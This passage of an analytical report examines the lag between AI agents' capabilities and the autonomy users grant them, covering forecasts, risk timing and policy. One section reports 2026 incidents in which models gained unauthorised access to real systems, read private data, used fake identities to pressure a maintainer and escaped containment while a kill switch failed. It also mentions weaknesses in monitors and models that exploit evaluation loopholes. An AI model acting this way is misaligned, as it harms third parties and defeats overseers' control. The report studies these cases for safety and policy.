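Better sensors and software closed most of that gap, but the companies also had to show that the cars were safe. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving 100,000 miles a year each would take 25 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes are more common, so companies can compare those rates sooner, but most of the evidence still has to come from real roads.

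Liability has shifted away from the person in the car. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company. Waymo runs its own cars, so its passengers don't risk blame for a crash. But regulators can still withdraw permission quickly. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, abandoned robotaxis the following year.

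### Whether these cases predict anything about agents

The dates alone are little help in predicting how quickly agents will gain autonomy. Most of the time between demonstration and wide use went into building a machine that could do the whole job. The lift of 1894 could not serve a tall building, and the car of 1995 could not brake by itself. A user who withholds approval from an agent that can already do the task is closer to a building owner in 1950.

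From that point the changeover to automatic lifts still took about two decades, largely because owners had to refit or replace lifts building by building, as factory owners did with electric motors. Agents don't need refitting, and Anthropic changed the default for a large number of users in a day. Developers can also run thousands of copies of an agent in test environments at once, so they don't have to wait 25 years for evidence, although tests are still less convincing than real work.

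Liability carries over better to AI agents. Waymo's passengers and the clinics that use IDx-DR rely on a company that accepts liability for the machine. Developers of general-purpose agents would find it harder to do this, because they do not control what customers connect the agent to. A driverless taxi company chooses its cities and cars, while the developer of a coding agent may not know whether the next command will affect a test file or a hospital's records. Developers may therefore accept liability first for narrow products with fixed permissions.

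Lifts and driverless cars eventually operated without an attendant, but airliners, which have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, still carry two pilots. Software agents will probably split in the same way. If errors do little harm and the user bears them, changing a setting can close the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do almost at once. But when a doctor, a bank or a pilot has to answer to someone else, better agents may do more of the work for years while a person still signs off on it.

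## Forecasts of how fast the gap will close

Changing a default can close the gap between autonomy and capability overnight, but agents keep improving afterwards. To keep it closed, users have to give agents more autonomy at least as fast as the agents improve.

### The catch-up date

As in the formula for the lag, C (the longest task agents can do at the success rate users require) doubles every d_c months, and G (the longest task users allow) every d_g months. If R is today's ratio C/G, the gap is log2(R) doublings wide. It narrows by 1/d_g − 1/d_c doublings a month, so G reaches C after

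T = log2(R) / (1/d_g − 1/d_c)

months. If d_g is at least as long as d_c, users never catch up.

Suppose agents can do tasks four times as long as users allow, a gap of two doublings. Suppose also that capability doubles every 3.6 months, about midway between METR's estimates of 89 and 131 days for recent models. If autonomy doubles every three months, the gap shrinks by 1/3 − 1/3.6 = 1/18 of a doubling each month and closes in 36 months. If autonomy doubles every two months, the gap closes in nine months.

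A fixed target is much easier to reach. Autonomy will be four times today's level after two doublings, or 2 × d_g months, regardless of how frontier capabilities change.

| Autonomy doubles every | Users allow what agents can do today | Users allow what agents can do by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | after 4 months | after 9 months |
| 3 months | after 6 months | after 36 months |
| 3.5 months | after 7 months | after 21 years |
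| 4 months | after 8 months | never |
| 8 months | after 16 months | never |

Two people may therefore agree about every number even if one predicts that users will soon trust agents with today's tasks and the other predicts that the gap will never close.

The catch-up date is very sensitive to errors in the two growth rates because it depends on the small difference between them. If autonomy doubles every three months, it catches up in about 20 months under METR's 131-day estimate of capability's doubling time, but never under its 89-day estimate. R is also uncertain. If horizons are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the 36-month figure could be anywhere from 14 to 58 months.

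Nobody has a reliable figure for d_g. In Anthropic's February study, the longest Claude Code turns grew fast enough to double about every three and a half months, but then got shorter. Later figures of 55 and 94 minutes come from other groups of users, so they can't extend the series.

Autonomy may also grow in jumps. Auto mode multiplied the time Claude works between interruptions by nine. If a new default did the same to G, users with a fourfold gap would be allowing tasks 2.25 times as long as agents could do reliably. If those users left the setting alone, agents would be able to do longer tasks than it allowed in about four months.

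Task length also becomes a less clear measure in the longer scenarios. At the assumed rate, capability doubles ten times in 36 months, so agents that now manage four-hour tasks would manage tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Cotra doubts that many software tasks of that size exist. Debugging one failing test is a single one-hour task, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks that a team can split up. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and so make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, a user could delegate a year's work in week-long pieces and check each one, which would make it unclear whether the user was granting a week of autonomy or a year.

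### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so evidence about capability alone can't refute their forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, they told readers disappointed by the model that this was no reason to join their side, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to leave it. They expect the world in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025.

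Their case begins with safety. They examined about 50 applications of software used to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

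This is good evidence about hospitals and courts, but much weaker evidence about work where mistakes are easy to reverse, including much of what coding agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction here to "high-consequence tasks".

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can learn some things only from real use. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed tests in more realistic conditions and those tests produced better data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. They expect a milder version of this problem with agents that book travel or serve customers. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive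 data, so the learning may have to happen again in each sector or even each company.

The best reply is that agents pool experience in a way employees can't. A developer can turn one customer's failure into a test that every later version has to pass. Unwritten knowledge is a harder obstacle, though the OpenAI team that let Codex write its whole product recorded much of what it knew in files within five months. That team was building something new and knew what it wanted. A hospital with forty years of established practices has more to write down, and its staff may disagree about what those practices are.

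Finally, they argue that organisations change slowly, as factories did after electrification. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption of generative AI may have been much slower than that of computers if one considers how intensively people used each.

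A new company, however, can arrange its work around agents from the start, without waiting for an old building to wear out. If such companies take customers from established ones, the economy can change faster than any individual firm does.

### The case for a few years

People who expect rapid diffusion often point out that a developer can deliver software to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people take longer to start using a product, because they have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks. But they also give one of the best examples of rapid diffusion. Hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release. GPT-5 then chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Auto mode did something similar for approvals in Claude Code.

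A default setting can stop an agent from pausing at every command, but the user still has to think of a five-hour job, describe it and want the result. Instant distribution is therefore a strong reason to expect settings to change quickly in products people already use, but only a weak reason to expect people to hand over more work as quickly.

Competition could push reluctant users to delegate more to agents. One forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects slow adoption to delay effects on jobs in the very short run, but suggests watching power users as well as laggards, since power users may put competitive pressure on everyone else. That pressure depends on agents lowering costs even after firms pay for checking and mistakes. A software company can find out within weeks whether a rival's agents do so, but a law firm that delegates carelessly may look efficient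 for years before its contracts fail. Competitors who can't tell carelessness from skill have reason to hold back, or to copy the mistake. The hub's forecasters expect total American employment to change by +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. These numbers don't measure autonomy, but they would be surprisingly small if most firms were about to hand long tasks to agents.

The boldest argument is that AI will speed up its own adoption, since agents can already write the tests, documents and access rules that make delegation safer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the enormous cost of keeping it. Even if an agent could quickly design a better system, the agencies, airlines and unions would still have to agree on it.

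AI that speeds up adoption can also speed up AI research, which further weakens this argument for expecting the *gap* to close. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If a similar speed-up cut d_c from 3.6 months to 1.8, even users who doubled the autonomy they grant every two months would never catch up. Without the speed-up, they would catch up in nine months.

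The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Autonomy is already growing rapidly in coding tools, where developers can change the defaults and users can undo most mistakes. Greater autonomy could still plausibly take decades for decisions that expose someone to a lawsuit or a patient to harm. In either setting, the gap can widen even as autonomy rises, because neither argument implies that users will grant autonomy faster than capabilities improve.

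### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts are about AI capability or use, and few are about how much people will let agents do. The most systematic source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel includes about 340 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

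In the first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. The public expected 10%. The experts' median for 2027 was 8%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a play-money prediction market. The few people who traded there had a median just above 20% for 2030, slightly higher than the experts'.

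An increase from 4.1% to 18% of work hours by 2030 means the share doubles about every 32 months, roughly nine times the doubling time assumed for capability. The comparison is rough because a share of work hours can't exceed 100%, while task length has no such limit.

Assisted hours are also a poor measure of autonomy. An hour that an office worker spends rewriting emails with a chatbot counts as assisted, even though the worker has delegated almost nothing. An agent that works through the night while its user sleeps adds no work hours. Assisted hours can even fall as autonomy rises, for example when a programmer who used to sit with an agent for six hours a day learns to brief it in one hour and leave.

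LEAP's forecast for driverless taxis comes closer to measuring autonomy, since nobody sits behind the wheel. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, which means their share would double about once a year. The public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%, although the panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on most questions.

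The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports another indirect forecast, from the survey of November and December 2025. Panellists estimated when three companies with at most five full-time employees each would first have reached a value of $10 billion each. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would probably have to leave most of its work to agents. But the forecast is only loosely about autonomy, because the company could also rely on contractors, or owe its high value to investors' enthusiasm.

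Experts' forecasts vary widely around all these medians. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of this variation to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explains very little of the variation. Economists, despite their reputation for scepticism, gave much the same forecasts as people in the AI industry.

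### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast capabilities would improve.

| Forecast | Made in | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | November–December 2025 | 33% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
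| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2025 (LEAP experts) | 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

In January, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might recently have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from 12 hours in February would require a doubling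 about every 3.3 months.

It is hard to tell whether agents have reached that level. Both of Cotra's forecasts refer to a task suite that METR considers unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so even the original 24 hours is too long for it to measure well. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build new tasks that were hard enough, and without them a forecast may not be resolvable even if agents have already reached the level it predicts.

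LEAP's forecast for eight-hour tasks looks less accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would succeed at 80% of such tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond that. Agents would get there in about five months, around October 2026, at 3.6 months per doubling, or early in 2027 at the old seven-month rate.

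The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, and then to take another three or four years to reach eight hours. That would be a severe slowdown, starting almost at once. Some experts may have had reasons to expect one. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that each doubling is equally hard, but their analysis includes no particular reason for a slowdown just above three hours.

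Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many such forecasts, including those he made as a LEAP panellist. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new trend. Cotra's increase from just under 20 hours to 24 was a similar compromise.

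Forecasts of how AI would affect the economy have held up better. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The forecast that 4% of work hours would be AI-assisted was too low, but only by a factor of 1.4. It was also odd, since the share was already at least that high in November 2024. The share will reach about 13% by the end of 2030 if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year as it did up to the end of 2025, or about 26% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The experts' forecast of 18% is between the two and still looks reasonable.

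This record suggests that forecasters should expect more of agents, but should not expect people's use of them to exceed forecasts in the same way. That combination widens the gap. The main reason for doubt is that benchmarks may exaggerate how fast the frontier is moving as well as how far it has moved. Naam reports that the length of task AI could do with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results would predict. If benchmarks do exaggerate the frontier's speed, d_c is longer for messy work than for tests, and users doing such work have less to catch up with.

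### Questions that data could settle

A useful forecast of autonomy needs a measure that someone will collect again, a threshold, and a date. Existing studies provide starting values for three forecasting questions, and a fourth would need new data.

| Measure | Latest figure | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length among the open-source developers whom Stanford researchers follow | 55 minutes, February–September 2026 | Over 2 hours | February–September 2027 |
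| Share of tool calls on Anthropic's public API with a human apparently involved | 73%, published February 2026 | Below 50% | End of 2027 |
| Share of organisations with autonomous agents that already let them change live systems without human review, in VentureBeat's survey | 32%, August 2026 | At least 50% | August 2027 |
| Growth in the human time needed for tasks that users delegate without supervision, compared with growth in METR's 80% horizon | None | Delegated tasks grow by the larger factor | 2026 to 2027 |

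If turns reached two hours, autonomy measured by turn length would have doubled about every eleven months. Turns would have to reach about nine hours to keep pace with a capability that doubles every 3.6 months.

To measure a change in the share of tool calls with a human involved, Anthropic would have to run the same classifier on the old and new samples, because a newer Claude might be better at identifying calls with no human involved. VentureBeat would have to survey the same organisations twice to rule out a change in who responds.

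Only an answer to the last question would show whether users are catching up, because it would measure autonomy and capability in the same unit. Researchers could draw a few hundred tasks from each year's published agent logs, keep those that the agent finished without approvals or interruptions, and have experienced programmers estimate how long each would take a human. The estimates would be rough, but an error that doubled all of them in both years would not affect the measured growth. Suppose the 90th percentile of these estimates rose from 40 minutes to 80 while METR's 80% horizon rose from three hours to twelve. Users would be allowing tasks twice as long as before, but the horizon would have grown from 4.5 times the length of those tasks to nine times.

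## What the delay means for the timing of AI risks

If users hold agents back from what they can do, the dangers of capable agents may arrive later than the capability does. The reassuring view of this delay can be called the buffer argument:

1. An agent can do serious harm only if it has both the capability and the room to act, meaning access to the right systems and time before anyone stops it.
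2. Agents get that room later than they get the capability.
3. So the harm arrives later than the capability.
4. People use the time in between to learn how agents fail and to prepare.

Suppose defences against some danger take 15 months to build, counting from the day agents first show the capability. If users granted autonomy at once, society would be exposed for all 15 months. If they waited ten months, it would be exposed for five.

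The opposite view is that the lag lets risk build up, because a wide gap can close suddenly after a price cut, a new default or a competitor's success. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a ten-month lag contains 2.8 doublings, so agents can do tasks about seven times as long as users allow. People can adjust if autonomy rises in step with capability, because the permitted task length then grows by about 21% a month, but it would grow sevenfold overnight if the gap closed all at once. With a new model every eleven weeks, users would then have to catch up on about four generations of models at the same time.

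The buffer argument can still hold if the gap closes suddenly. If preparation takes 15 months and the ten-month lag ends after only four, society is exposed for 11 months instead of the 15 it would face with no lag. The stored-risk argument also assumes that people learn about agents by using them, not just by having time to think. If preparation starts only when users hand over real work, society is exposed for all 15 months however long the lag was, and the agents are more capable by then.

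The delay allows time for some preparations but postpones those that depend on experience with agents in use. Engineers can repair known security holes and legislators can write laws before users delegate much to agents. But insurers can't price a risk without claims, and developers can't fix a failure that occurs only in hospitals until hospitals use agents. Suppose one delegated task in 10,000 causes a particular kind of small accident, and developers need to see 100 of these accidents before they can prevent them. That takes a million tasks, or ten months if users delegate 100,000 a month. If users delegate half as many, accidents happen half as often, but the remedy takes 20 months.

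The three triggers also differ in how suddenly they could work. A price cut may lead people to run more agents, but it gives them no new reason to trust one with a serious mistake. A competitor's success takes months to notice and longer to copy. A new default can take effect overnight, as auto mode did in Claude Code. That change, however, came with a classifier to block dangerous actions and mostly affected work that users can undo. Personal agents with access to email and payment accounts are more worrying, because one change of default could affect millions of people and many of the mistakes would harm people other than the user.

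### A few permissive users

When a single agent can cause a harm, caution by most users does little to prevent it. Suppose ten million people use agents, and an agent with unrestricted access has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a particular disaster.

| Users who grant unrestricted access | Average wait for the first disaster |
|---|---|
| All ten million | 4 days |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 100 years |

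If 99% of users are careful, they prevent about 99% of ordinary accidents but postpone the first disaster by only a year. The delay is long only if permissive users are extremely rare.

Broad grants of autonomy are not rare in software, where many Claude Code users skip permission requests and many companies let agents change live systems without review. Few of these grants are unrestricted, because other software still blocks some actions. Nobody has published how many users give an agent unrestricted permission, which is the most important number for this risk.

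### Attackers

Users withhold autonomy because an agent's mistakes hurt them, but when a criminal uses an agent for fraud or break-ins, most of the damage falls on other people. If an attacker loses only a hundredth as much from a failed attempt as they gain from a successful one, the delegation rule requires a success rate of only about 1%.

With GPT-5's slope and a four-month doubling time, agents reach a 1% success rate on a task about 33 months before they reach 50%. A company that loses ten times as much from a failure as it gains from a success should wait until 16 months after agents reach 50%, so an attacker for whom 1% is enough could start about four years earlier than the company. The real difference is probably smaller, because the fitted curve is unreliable at such low success rates, an agent that fails at a task once usually fails at it again, and attackers risk prison. Even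 so, the lag in ordinary use is a poor guide to when misuse will begin.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. The main constraint on attackers is the safeguards that developers build into their models. Slow delegation may even help attackers, because a security team responds more slowly when its agent has to wait for approval before each repair.

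### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies can use their newest models before any customer does, and they decide for themselves how much autonomy to allow. The most detailed public evidence on the effects is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

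METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before rests partly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

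According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

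If overall progress doubles, the boost to the researchers must be much larger than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without having worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more computing power, which contributes growth k, and from better methods, which contribute growth m. If total growth doubles while k stays the same, methods must contribute 2(m + k) − k, or 2m + k. If k and m start out equal, that is three times as much as before.

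Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with no extra computing power for experiments then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

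The result depends heavily on METR's headline figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula gives a factor of 1.8 for methods and about three for labour. The informal reports are weak evidence because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The amount of code merged is not conclusive either, although Kwa cites Anthropic's figure that contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

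METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers firmer evidence on a narrower question. In this small experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compared a newer model with an older one, on a single well-defined task, the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

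This evidence weakens the buffer argument. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress before it had full autonomy, while people were still directing the most important work.

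When research is faster, agents also improve more during a lag of the same length. If the length of tasks they can do doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a ten-month lag would contain 5.6 doublings instead of 2.8. Agents could then do tasks about 47 times as long as users allowed, instead of seven times. The public may not anticipate this. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump.

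Supervision inside the companies has had weaknesses too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Agents that go beyond their limits

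The buffer argument assumes that agents have only the room that people give them. Several incidents in 2026 count against this.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth. In all four, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

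In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up on a task that had become impossible, but a fault in the test software kept it running. According to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), the model then got into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. It said it believed the machine was part of the exercise, and it stopped only when it reached its token limit.

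The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a different test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that in one case it used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

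Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its own four. This is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but it doesn't give a useful failure rate, because few of those transcripts would have involved a live connection. The rate of nine in 43 doesn't reflect everyday use either, because the task was to break into a simulated network and the safeguards were off.

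Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, which are motivated reasoning, where a model rationalizes the conclusion that suits its task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. In Anthropic's own four cases, its partner had mistakenly given the models freedom to act, so better security might have been enough to prevent those incidents.

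OpenAI's incident in September is harder to explain as a mistaken grant of autonomy. An internal research model exploited a network configuration error to get limited internet access, which the company had meant to block. The Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026) says that monitoring detected the breach on 20 September and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the kill switch failed.

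Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had already paused frontier training efforts that August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for the slowdown: early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

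OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for gaps in the barriers meant to contain models. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though that is long enough for an agent to delete a database. Output also stops if the control system fails. OpenAI concedes that these measures can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay contained.

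All these models were in training or under test, where nobody approves each step because nothing real is supposed to be at stake. New models may therefore get their longest unsupervised runs before any customer has decided whether to trust them. Customers' caution is supposed to limit harm after release, but it gives no protection during training and testing, when safety depends on the barrier around the test environment.

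### Whether people use the time

Both companies changed their practices within weeks of these incidents, which supports the premise that people learn during the delay. But they learned from agents reaching real systems, not from a period of calm. Ordinary tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

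Governments face what their report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. A lag between capability and autonomy eases the dilemma only if evidence accumulates during the lag. The EU has postponed its human oversight rules for the first group of high-risk systems by 16 months, which is longer than most of the estimated lags in coding.

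A 2025 forecasting exercise suggests how much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns the delay. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were told to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, their medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%.

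The specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as an unprecedented change in world energy use, the specialists' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. Superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to hinder such events. With only 18 participants, the results are tentative, but they suggest that two people can agree about capability and still disagree almost completely about danger because one expects the world to adopt the technology slowly.

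### Which risks the lag delays

| Risk | Does slow delegation delay it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in ordinary use | Yes | They happen in work that users hand over |
| Loss of jobs | Partly | Firms can cut staff while people still check the agents' work |
| Misuse | Hardly | Attackers bear little of the cost of failure |
| Accelerated AI research | Hardly | Developers set their own limits, and supervised agents already help |
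| Loss of human control | Only by some routes | An agent could escape from its developer before customers trust it |

Waiting prevents many accidents rather than just postponing them. With a four-month doubling time and GPT-5's slope, a team that waits 16 months after agents reach 50% success on a task will see them fail about one time in ten instead of one in two. But waiting doesn't reduce failures that better models share with worse ones, such as misreading a vague instruction, until somebody has noticed the problem.

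Job losses depend on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, but ten minutes to specify and review if an agent does it. One person can then do the work of six without granting the agent any autonomy, and a firm with a fixed amount of work could cut a team of twelve to two. If specifying and reviewing take 50 minutes, as they might for a difficult contract, the firm still needs ten of the twelve. Slow delegation therefore protects jobs longest where review takes a long time. If the firm sells more because its costs have fallen, it may not cut jobs at all.

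Humans could lose control gradually, if organisations hand so many decisions to agents that they can no longer take them back. Users' reluctance delays this, because each step requires someone to grant agents more autonomy. A developer could also lose control of a model during training or internal use. The incidents of 2026 were far less serious, but they happened in these same settings, where customers' caution would not have prevented them.

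### Policies that preserve the delay

People who value the buffer have reason to protect it with rules. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest proposal. It describes a scale of autonomy that starts with a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next. At higher levels the model chooses which tools to use, then decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code.

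Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as users give up control. A small inaccuracy can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, and the error can then grow over many steps. An outsider who hijacks the agent can obtain private data and use it to find more victims. More autonomy also has benefits, such as help that needs less guidance, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

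The proposal is unclear about which agents it would rule out. On the scale, any agent that writes and runs its own code is fully autonomous, which would rule out the coding agents programmers now use every day. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A company could keep its agent outside that definition by setting very loose constraints. Keeping a person involved may not help much either, since Mitchell and colleagues argue in the later *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the overseer.

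A more modest policy is to tie safety thresholds to autonomy as well as capability. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches this threshold when progress is at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

That threshold has proved hard to apply. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic said in a later securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"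 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below two. A rule about autonomy would be easier to check. For example, it might require stronger safeguards before internal agents can start large training runs without approval, and an auditor could look up whether they have that permission. But what an agent is permitted to do can differ greatly from what it can do in practice. Staff could approve requests without reading them, and OpenAI's model reached the internet although the company had forbidden it. An autonomy threshold therefore needs tests of whether the barriers stop agents and whether people refuse bad requests.

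### Policies that rely on experience

If people learn mainly from use, the priority is to monitor agents after release. Mitchell and colleagues argue in later work that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance, and that most organisations cannot afford to test long tasks thoroughly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with separate safeguards, which implies that monitoring should start well before customers get the model.

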